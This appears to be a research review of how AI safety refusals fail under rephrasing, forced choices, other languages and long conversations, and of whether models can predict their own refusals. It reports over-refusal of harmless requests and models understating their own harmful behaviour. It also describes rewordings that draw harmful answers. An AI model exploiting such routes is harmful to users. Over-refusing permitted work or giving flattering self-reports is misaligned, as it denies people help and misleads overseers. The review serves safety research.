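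The more recent multiple-choice results are harder to dismiss. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions in Chinese and English in which every option was harmful and none allowed the model to decline. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats, from an open question to a forced choice with further demands. They separately counted "severe" answers, which contained concrete steps or made the harm substantially easier to carry out. The average rate of severe answers rose from about 5% for open questions to just over 50% when the model had to pick an option and explain its choice.

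Individual models varied widely around the average. By the broader count of harmful answers, GPT-5 peaked at 4.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 43.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 96.7%. Adding an option to refuse brought the rate close to zero for several of the stronger models, which suggests that they had refused less often because they had no way to decline.

A model that scores low on these questions may still be unsafe on others. When other models wrote the questions, in Chinese only, Claude Sonnet 4's peak rose to between 57% and almost 100%, depending on which model wrote them, and GPT-5's ranged from 12% to 83%. Chen and colleagues treat the model-written questions as stress tests and note that the wording, or how close the questions came to the boundary of what is harmful, may explain part of the increase.

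It is debatable whether any of this counts as natural shift. Chen and colleagues describe their user as an attacker, and few people would innocently write a question whose possible answers are all harmful. Such a question could still arise by accident in software that makes a model sort entries or fill in forms without letting it decline. Nobody knows how often that happens.

### Length of conversation

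In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. This is a natural shift because a person in distress is not looking for weaknesses in the software. The admission is credible, since a company has little reason to invent such a flaw, but OpenAI gave no failure rates and did not say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears.

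OpenAI has since claimed that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, which would leave very different amounts of risk. The results also come from internal tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult, so they are not estimates of how often real conversations go wrong.

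The May 2026 update also addresses a somewhat different problem from the one OpenAI described in 2025, in which a model applies a rule correctly at first and later stops applying it. The update is mostly about recognizing that earlier messages can change the meaning of a later request that looks harmless by itself. A model could get better at this and still become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. A clean test would put the same request at the start of a conversation and again after a hundred ordinary messages, but there seems to be no independent test of this kind on current models. Planned sequences such as those of Ren and colleagues can't replace it because they are adversarial.

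### Why the form of a request affects refusal

One explanation is mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues' 2023 idea that a model's abilities carry over to new inputs more widely than its safety training does. Mou and colleagues apply this idea to types of task, arguing that developers design safety training around answers the model writes itself, so the training does not prepare it to choose between answers or judge them. If this explanation is right, safety gaps should appear where a model is competent but has seen few safety examples, and they should close when developers add such examples. Where a model is barely competent, it should produce nonsense more often than harmful output.

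In Marx and Dunaiski's single-message test, the language of a request affected how often models gave irrelevant or garbled answers, but had no clear effect on how often they gave harmful ones. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that when a fixed rule rewrites the input, models often remain good at the task but become much less safe, although this shift is artificial and lies outside ordinary language. Klerings and colleagues cut a model's worst-case rate of harmful answers from 85% to 8% by retraining it on more varied grammar. Added training examples may also explain the smaller gap between languages, but the re-tests do not show what the companies changed.

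A second explanation is that refusal depends partly on surface cues, which are features of a request that have nothing to do with harm. For example, a model might learn to refuse harmful requests phrased as commands without learning that the phrasing is irrelevant. Retraining on more varied examples would help here too, because it would break the link between the cue and the refusal, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The two are easier to tell apart by changing only the cue. If the second explanation is right, the model's decision should change even though it still detects the harm.

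Klerings and colleagues tested this prediction with a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. It was about 70% accurate on commands and about as accurate on the other grammatical forms. Rewording a request therefore did not make its harm harder to detect from this activity. The result would be stronger if the classifier had been more accurate, since guessing at random would have scored 50%.

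The researchers then searched Gemma 2 2B for internal features that respond to grammar and influence refusal, and found one that responded to imperative verbs. When they artificially strengthened it, the model refused all the harmful requests that it had previously answered when they were not phrased as commands. Strengthening randomly chosen features had this effect only 18% of the time. Weakening the imperative feature stopped the model from refusing 23% of harmful commands, but only 8% of the commands then drew a harmful answer. Command form is therefore part of what triggers refusal in this model, but harmful content can often trigger it alone. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, although the researchers found comparable features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

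These cues probably come from uneven training data. Klerings and colleagues found that commands were heavily over-represented in three open datasets used for later training. Xiao and colleagues deliberately created a cue by training Llama 3.1 8B on harmless instructions in a single style. The model became more likely to answer harmful requests, especially those in the same style. Much of the increase remained when they paraphrased the style instruction, so the model had learned to respond to the kind of answer requested, not just a fixed phrase.

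Here, familiarity with a style made the model less safe, because all the training examples in that style were harmless. The simplest version of mismatched generalization predicts the opposite, that a model should be safer on familiar styles than on unfamiliar ones. Mixing 50 refusals in the same style into 10,000 harmless instructions prevented this loss of safety. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Safety depends on whether the safety examples cover the same styles and forms as the rest of the training, and where they don't, the model can learn a misleading cue.

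The third explanation is that the changed request is ambiguous. A question about how people committed a crime in the past may come from a history student, and answering it may be reasonable. If so, people should rate the reworded requests as less harmful, and the answers should be less useful to a wrongdoer. The model should also refuse again when further wording makes the harmful intent clear.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions still worked on OpenAI's o1-preview for 78% of requests, with 20 attempts per request, but many of the answers were generic and less useful to an attacker. In Chen and colleagues' study, many models gave harmful answers less often when the question also demanded a concrete procedure, perhaps because the demand made the harmful purpose easier to notice. For Qwen3-Max in Chinese, the rate fell from 66% to 20%.

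Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. An accurate translation is no more ambiguous than the original, yet translation once had one of the largest recorded effects. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to a model's internal patterns for harmful English requests. This result is a correlation, but it fits limited safety training better than ambiguity. Ambiguity also does not explain why strengthening a feature for imperative verbs would restore a refusal. Ambiguity is most plausible as an explanation for past-tense questions and requests for news stories, where the rewording changes what the user appears to want.

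### Refusing harmless requests

If refusal partly follows surface cues, some harmless requests should suffer for their form. Klerings and colleagues tested this with 100 harmless requests on topics similar to those of the harmful ones. Gemma 2 2B gave these results with one answer per request:

| Form of the request | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
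| Command | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | 17 | 17 |
| Noun phrase in place of the verb | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

Safeguards worked best when requests were phrased as commands or statements, but these forms also led to the most unnecessary refusals. A tester who looked only at harmful requests would conclude that the model handles commands perfectly, even though it refused a quarter of the harmless commands. These unnecessary refusals seem to be limited to sensitive subjects, since a separate check found no evidence that the command form alone makes the model refuse everyday requests.

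Language may have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that recent frontier models may treat Korean as a sign of risk, which would make them more cautious with everyone who writes in it. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic to measure this excess caution, and they report a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A lower rate of harmful answers in Korean therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

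Training a model to close a gap can also make it refuse harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the success rate of past-tense questions fell from 74% to 24%, while the refusal rate on borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the examples, the success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61% of them, with no further gain in safety.

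## What it means for a model to know its own gaps

Closing a safety gap can make a model refuse more harmless requests, so a developer should find out where the gaps are before training against them. Asking the model would be an easy way to start. But a model can "know" its gaps in several senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

### Four abilities

| Ability | What the tester asks | How the tester checks |
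|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Is this request or answer harmful? | Compare the verdict with human labels |
| Self-prediction | Would you help with this request? | Send the request and read the reply |
| Naming gaps | On what kinds of request would you fail? | Send a sample of each kind |
| Producing failures | Write a request that you would wrongly answer | Send what the model wrote |

Each ability can occur without the other three. Three invented models and one real experiment illustrate this.

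The first model labels every harmful request correctly, but it answers the ones phrased in the past tense. It predicts that it would refuse every harmful request, so its predictions are wrong for the past-tense ones. It doesn't name this gap or any other, and when a tester asks it to write a harmful request that it would answer, it writes blunt commands, which it then refuses.

The second model is a poor judge of harm. It classifies a dangerous question in old-fashioned English as harmless and correctly predicts that it would answer. But someone has to supply the question before the model can make that prediction. To name or produce a failure, the model would have to search for inputs itself, and it has nothing to guide the search.

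The third model was trained on text describing weaker safeguards in low-resource languages, and it correctly lists this among its own weaknesses. But its Zulu is bad, so it misjudges which Zulu requests are harmful, can't predict which ones it would answer, and can't write one that gets past its safeguards.

Perez and colleagues' question-writing model is a real example of the fourth ability. Its training did not require it to judge harm, predict a reply or describe the weakness it exploited. Its target was a separate chatbot, but a developer could train a model against a copy of itself in the same way.

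Real models can also learn a behaviour long before they can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden, randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and the training examples showed only choices. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices and compared them with the preferences it stated. Partway through training, the inferred preferences had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but the stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with the inferred ones. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. In a related run, models with 4 and 8 billion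 parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

A model may therefore follow a habit from its safety training, including a bad one, without being able to describe it.

### Self-knowledge and general knowledge

Language models are trained on text that includes a lot about the weaknesses of language models. A model that lists past-tense questions among its weak spots may be right, but another model trained on the same papers could have predicted the same weakness. A model has privileged access only if it can use information about itself that an equally informed outside observer cannot.

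The difference matters because published weaknesses go out of date. The language gap has narrowed considerably in some models since 2023, so a model that repeats the early findings may report a gap that its developer has already closed.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They used nine behavioural tests, covering matters such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to a user's pushback. Each test had many conditions. In the pushback test, for example, a condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. They then asked for a prediction of each rate and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They did this for six small and mid-sized models and three frontier ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier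 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These were the average correlations:

| Source of the prediction | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

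Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The bottom row has an unfair advantage because it averages several answers, which cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison tests one model's answers about itself against both its own behaviour and other models' behaviour. The answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better.

If models all behave alike, each has little to know about itself in particular. This was roughly the case on the test of academic ability, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On tests of whether agents follow company policies, the share was as high as 97%, but those tests involve long interactions and the models saw only the opening situation, so their poor predictions may not be good evidence about self-knowledge. The demographic bias test is probably better evidence, because models also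 differed a lot on it and the questions were short. There, predictions had the same correlation, 0.26, whether the models were asked about "you" or about AI agents in general.

The one clear effect of the word "you" was to lower models' estimates for harmful behaviours by 15 percentage points, compared with their estimates for a generic agent. A tester who asks a model about its own safety gaps should expect the same flattering bias.

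### Evidence for privileged access

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether it would favour the more profitable option. They then ran the model on the prompt to check. Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

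The researchers next trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model can only learn about itself from examples, the two should predict equally well. On tasks that neither had seen in training, they did not:

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
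|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

More examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

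Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer internally and then read off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why self-prediction failed for long answers. Models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the length of their response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Self-prediction also failed on the behaviour closest to a safety problem, which was whether Llama would change its answer after a user questioned it. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

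*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead of direct predictions. Outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations of its answers than from other models' explanations, even those of stronger models. The Gemma 3 models showed this advantage even though they write no reasoning before answering. For models that do, some of the advantage could come from access to that reasoning.

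### Similarity and visible cues

A model could predict its own behavior better than other models' behavior just because it resembles itself more than it resembles them. If it used no information about its own workings and predicted that every model would answer the way it is inclined to answer, it would predict itself well and a very different model badly.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they calculated which sentence each model's internal probabilities favoured, and separately asked the model which was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model,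 but they didn't. One model's answers tended to fit another's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, and comparing a model with itself didn't improve the fit any further. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

This does not refute Binder and colleagues' finding, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before that training. But it does show that Binder and colleagues' study lacked near-twins as a control. Similarity alone does not easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, but a near-twin with the same extra training might have predicted that behaviour just as well.

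A related doubt applies to models that describe habits they have acquired. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then described their code as insecure. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the pre-training text may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of that kind. The hidden preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment were random, which avoids this problem. But even accurate reports of those preferences are not privileged under the strict definition, because the researchers could recover the preferences by watching the model choose.

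Other apparent self-knowledge comes from cues that anyone can see. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choice is) was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

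In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found the same weakness in experiments that had looked more rigorous. Earlier researchers had grouped texts by a model's internal activity and shown that the model could learn to predict the groups from examples. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only the input words, and these did as well as the models or better. When the researchers made the groups arbitrary, so that the text's meaning no longer indicated the group, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the largest group.

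Training can also make a model better at predicting its own behaviour without showing that it has privileged access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched real user conversations for odd behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleadingly named parameters. They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a new source, but they may simply have learned what to look for in a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the improvement came from privileged access.

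### Injected concepts

An experimenter can rule out visible cues by changing a model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To isolate the pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the internal activity the word produces and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it could not have relied on seeing the word in its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to notice one.

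This is good evidence that internal information can reach a model's reports, but it is less clear what that information is. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but they left its internal activity unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. They may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, because outsiders cannot alter those models' internal activity.

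Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion with two larger open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at one of the more promising settings an injection led the model to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

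These experiments partly support both sides of the dispute. A model's report can depend on internal information that its input does not contain, as Binder and colleagues argued. But that information may be crude, and a vague signal that something is odd would not tell a developer which kinds of request the model needs to handle better. Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model to represent its own states as states, not merely be affected by them. They accept that the internal simulation Binder and colleagues propose would count as privileged access without meeting this standard. A tester does not need the stricter standard, because a correct forecast is just as useful if it comes from simulation.

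### A crossed test

None of these experiments asked a model to find its own safety gaps. To test for privileged access there, a researcher should have every model nominate inputs for every model, including itself. All the models should get the same instructions, the same background information and the same number of nominations. The researcher then sends each nominated input to its target and counts how many draw harmful answers. Suppose that models A and B give these (invented) results:

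| Nominations written by | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

A seems to know itself. Its nominations work better on itself than on B, and they work better on A than B's nominations do. But both models' nominations succeed 20 points more often on A than on B, so A is simply the weaker target. A's nominations also beat B's by 10 points on either target, so A is the better finder. These two differences account for the whole table. What they leave unexplained is called the interaction:

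(A on A) + (B on B) − (A on B) − (B on A) = 60 + 30 − 40 − 50 = 0

If B's nominations had succeeded on B 50% of the time instead of 30%, the interaction would have been 20 points, which is an average self-advantage of 10 points per model.

For the prediction experiment of Binder and colleagues, the same sum gives 48.5 + 49.4 − 36.6 − 31.8 = 29.5 points, or nearly 15 per model. One model being a better predictor or easier to predict therefore can't fully explain their result.

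A positive interaction could still come from similarity between models, so the grid should include models that are nearly identical. If A's nominations work as well on a nearly identical model as on A, they reflect what the two models share. The researcher should also vary whether the instructions call the target "you" or describe it as another model, since the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found could hide real self-knowledge.

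Low failure rates need extra care because percentage points and ratios can disagree about whether a model has a self-advantage when the targets differ greatly in strength. Suppose that A's nominations succeed 6% of the time on A and 2% on B, while B's succeed 3% on A and 1% on B. The interaction is 2 percentage points, which looks like a self-advantage. But A's nominations are twice as successful as B's on both targets, and both models' nominations are three times as successful on A as on B, so the ratios show no self-advantage. A researcher should report both measures.

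The test also needs many nominations. With 100 in each cell of the first table, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 1,450 per cell. Both figures assume that the nominations are independent, so the test would need more if a model kept nominating variations on one idea.

Nobody seems to have published this test for safety gaps. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison comes closest, but they chose the situations for which the models predicted rates.

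### Whether a tester needs privileged access

A tester who only wants useful leads mostly doesn't need it. In the first table, the tester should ask A for nominations against both models, even though the interaction is zero. Leads are also easy to check because, as Binder and colleagues concede, anyone who wants to know what a model does in a given situation could just run the model.

The target model may not be the best source of leads on its own gaps. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average measured behaviour of other models correlated 0.53 with a model's own behaviour, far higher than the correlation for any of the model's predictions about itself. A tester with a limited budget might do better to start with inputs on which similar models have already failed.

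Privileged access would be more valuable for gaps peculiar to one model, which neither published research nor other models' failures would reveal. It would also be valuable if it saved work. Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same computation or less. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) offers some encouraging evidence of a saving. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe features of its own internal activity, and with 0.8% of the training data it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores. Qwen3 8B, trained to describe Llama's features, reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores with the same amount of data, and those final scores were lower than Llama's. Describing internal features is very different from finding safety gaps, though, and nobody has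 shown that the saving in training data carries over.

A developer can check whether a model's reports are out of date by closing a gap and asking again. Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour suggests that reports can change when the behaviour does, at least for short answers. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before.

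A model's claim that it has no other gaps is much harder to check than its report of a specific gap. A tester can confirm a reported gap by sending one request, but no number of refusals proves that every remaining kind of input is safe. A developer would need strong evidence of privileged access before relying on such a claim. Models also tend to understate their own harmful behaviour, which is a reason not to rely on the claim.

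## Whether models can predict their own refusals

Self-prediction is the easiest of the four abilities to test. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open model Llama 3.1 405B could predict their own refusals. Their predictions were right between 80.0% and 95.7% of the time. These scores are high, but an outsider could also have guessed many of the outcomes, and the study did not measure how often a model correctly predicted that it would give harmful help.

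### The experiment

Gondil put together 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud and hate speech. Each topic had five clearly safe requests, five edgy but harmless, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. The clearly harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public test set. Each request also had two paraphrases, so each model received 900 messages, except Llama, which received 1,070.

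The model first saw a message presented as one a user might send. It predicted whether it would refuse, then rated its confidence and the harmfulness of the request, each from 1 to 5. The same message then went to the model in a new conversation without the prediction. An automatic classifier sorted each reply into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted the first two as refusals.

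### Sensitivity and bias

A model that always predicts refusal will foresee every refusal, but its forecasts are worthless. To separate real discrimination from a habit of saying yes, Gondil used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint signals. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered messages for which it had wrongly predicted refusal. Then

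d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 if the model cannot distinguish the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and it rises as the model gets better at this. Bias, c, is negative if the model leans towards predicting refusal and positive if it leans towards predicting an answer.

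Suppose a model has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The z values are 1.645 and −1.282, so d′ is about 2.93 and c is about −0.18. The model discriminates well and predicts refusal slightly too readily. If it predicted refusal even more readily, its hit rate might rise to 99% and its false alarm rate to 25%. Its d′ would hardly change, but c would fall to about −0.8.

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c |
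|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama had the lowest accuracy despite its high sensitivity, because it often predicted refusals that did not happen. Its exact figures are uncertain because the d′ and c in the table imply a false alarm rate of about 22%, while its 68.7% accuracy on requests that it consistently answered implies about 31%.

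### Requests that drew mixed responses

The requests most relevant to natural shift are those that a model refused in one phrasing and answered in another. GPT-5.2 did this on 75 of the 300 requests, and the two Claude models each did it on 32 to 38. On these requests, the three closed models correctly predicted whether they would refuse only 66% to 79% of the time.

Models were barely better than a simple guess at predicting their responses to mixed requests, which they refused in some phrasings and answered in others. Each request had three phrasings with one reply each, so a mixed request was either refused once and answered twice or the reverse. Always guessing the model's more common response to each request would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 66% and 69% on the two kinds of mixed request, so it showed no ability to tell which phrasing would change its response. The Claude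 models scored 75% to 79%, which suggests some ability, but each had only about 100 such messages.

Gondil draws two stronger conclusions from these requests that the design cannot support. The first is that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Three replies can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The second is that d′ is 40% to 75% lower on mixed requests than on clear ones. For the closed models, a request counted as clearly safe only if the model answered all three phrasings, so there were no refusals to predict and no hit rate to calculate. The study's correction for extreme rates replaces the missing hit rate with 50%. Combining that value with GPT-5.2's 96.4% accuracy on safe requests gives almost exactly the published d′ of 1.78. Accuracy does drop on mixed requests, but the size of the drop in d′ is nearly meaningless.

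### Which errors matter for safety gaps

Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of the likely harmful messages and 9.0% of the borderline ones. Because there were twice as many borderline messages, those rates come to about 31 and 27 errors, nearly all of its 63. By topic, both Claude models did worst on weapons and almost perfectly on hate speech. Gondil suggests weapons are hard because history and chemistry questions overlap with dangerous ones. This is plausible, but GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech, and each topic had only 90 messages per model.

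In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered. If the answer was harmful, this is the worst kind of error for a developer, who would believe that a safeguard works when it does not. But many of the answers to borderline messages may have been appropriate. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline messages and 57% for likely harmful ones, without naming the model. The rates fit Sonnet 4's total number of refusals and are too low for GPT-5.2's. If they are Sonnet 4's, it answered nearly every borderline message, and over 40% of its wrongly predicted refusals were on these messages.

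For a harmful request, a forecast and a reply can combine in four ways:

| Forecast | The model refuses | The model gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| "I will refuse" | The safeguard works as predicted | The model misses a gap |
| "I will answer" | The forecast is a false lead | The model identifies a gap |

Only the bottom right cell contains cases where a model identified its own safety gap. Gondil's analysis groups those cases with every harmless question that a model correctly predicted it would answer. A model could therefore reach a d′ above 3 without identifying any safety gaps.

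Sonnet 4 refused 57% of the 150 likely harmful messages, so it answered about 64. It had wrongly predicted a refusal for at most 31 of those, so a rough estimate from the published figures is that it correctly predicted about half of its answers or slightly more. This is the closest the study comes to testing gap identification, but nobody rated how harmful the answers were. Sonnet 4 seems to have refused almost all of the clearly harmful messages, which left hardly any gaps to identify. The paraphrases were also mild, so the study did not test larger changes such as a different language or a long conversation.

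A better test would label separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the model refused. WildGuard, a set of labelled conversations, already does this (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *CourtGuard* also notes that some replies refuse at first and then give harmful help. If the classifier in Gondil's study labelled such a reply a partial refusal, the study would count a safety gap as a working safeguard.

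### What an outsider could have predicted

The study doesn't compare the models with an outside predictor, but its figures allow two rough comparisons. The d′ and c for Sonnet 4 imply that it refused about 235 of its 900 messages, so always predicting an answer would have been right about 74% of the time. A slightly more complex rule would predict refusal for the two most harmful levels and an answer for the other three. It would be wrong about the roughly 64 likely harmful messages that Sonnet 4 answered and very few others, so its accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 93.0% for Sonnet 4's own predictions.

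The comparison is slightly unfair to Sonnet 4, because it is easy to choose a rule after seeing the refusal rates. But anyone who can sort requests by harmfulness could have predicted Sonnet 4's refusals about as well as it did. Models may have made their forecasts the same way, by judging the harm and assuming they would refuse anything harmful enough. Gondil did not test whether a model's own harm ratings predict its refusals as well as its forecasts do, although the data for that test exist. Finding out whether a model also has privileged access would require a crossed test like that of Binder and colleagues.

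The wording of the prediction question may also have distorted the forecasts, because it mentions harm and an ordinary request does not. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that asking models to perform a safety check first greatly reduced their rate of harmful responses, to below 5% for several models, including GPT-4 Turbo. If the prediction question also makes a model more cautious, the model may correctly predict that it would refuse in that state, then answer the plain request. This could explain many of Sonnet 4's false alarms. The wording cannot be the only cause, however, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were given the same question and leaned slightly towards predicting that they would answer.

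### Confidence and human review

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that turn out to be correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|, summed over all groups

The calibration error was 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama. Gondil does not explain how the 1-to-5 ratings became percentages, so small differences between these values may not mean much. A model's confidence can also be unhelpful even when its error is low. A model that was right 96% of the time and always claimed to be 96% sure would have an error of zero, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which forecasts to doubt.

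Gondil proposes trusting forecasts with the top confidence rating and sending the rest to a person. The published figures show how well this would work. The last two columns of this table follow from them by arithmetic:

| Model | Messages sent to a person | Accuracy at top confidence | Accuracy at lower confidence | Share of wrong forecasts that the person would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.3% | 80% | 66% |
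| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% | 96.4% | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 89.8% | 83% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.9% | 76.3% | 94% | 6% |

A person who checked only the messages where Sonnet 4.5 gave its forecast less than the top confidence rating, about one in seven, would see two thirds of its wrong forecasts. This method fails for overconfident models because most of their errors carry the top rating and so go unchecked. Llama was more accurate when it was less confident. The method would have caught 6% of Llama's errors by checking 20.9% of its messages, while checking the same share at random would have caught about 21%.

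Having people review only the requests where a model is unsure whether it will refuse helps find wrong forecasts, but it can miss harmful answers even if the model is well calibrated. If the model is certain that it will help with a harmful request, and it does, the forecast is correct and no person sees the request. A developer looking for safety gaps should instead start with requests that the model confidently predicts it will help with and that a separate judge considers harmful.

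### The definition of refusal

The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline part of a request and offer something safer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, well below Llama's 79.7%. The ranking of the models therefore depends on the definition, though Gondil writes that the main findings hold under both.

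Part of the problem is that the models had to predict whether they would "refuse" without knowing whether partial help counted as refusing. A model that expects to explain the general chemistry but leave out the recipe could reasonably answer yes or no. The check on the automatic classifier is also limited evidence of its accuracy, because it covered 100 replies and the paper reports perfect agreement only for clearly safe requests, which are the easiest to classify.

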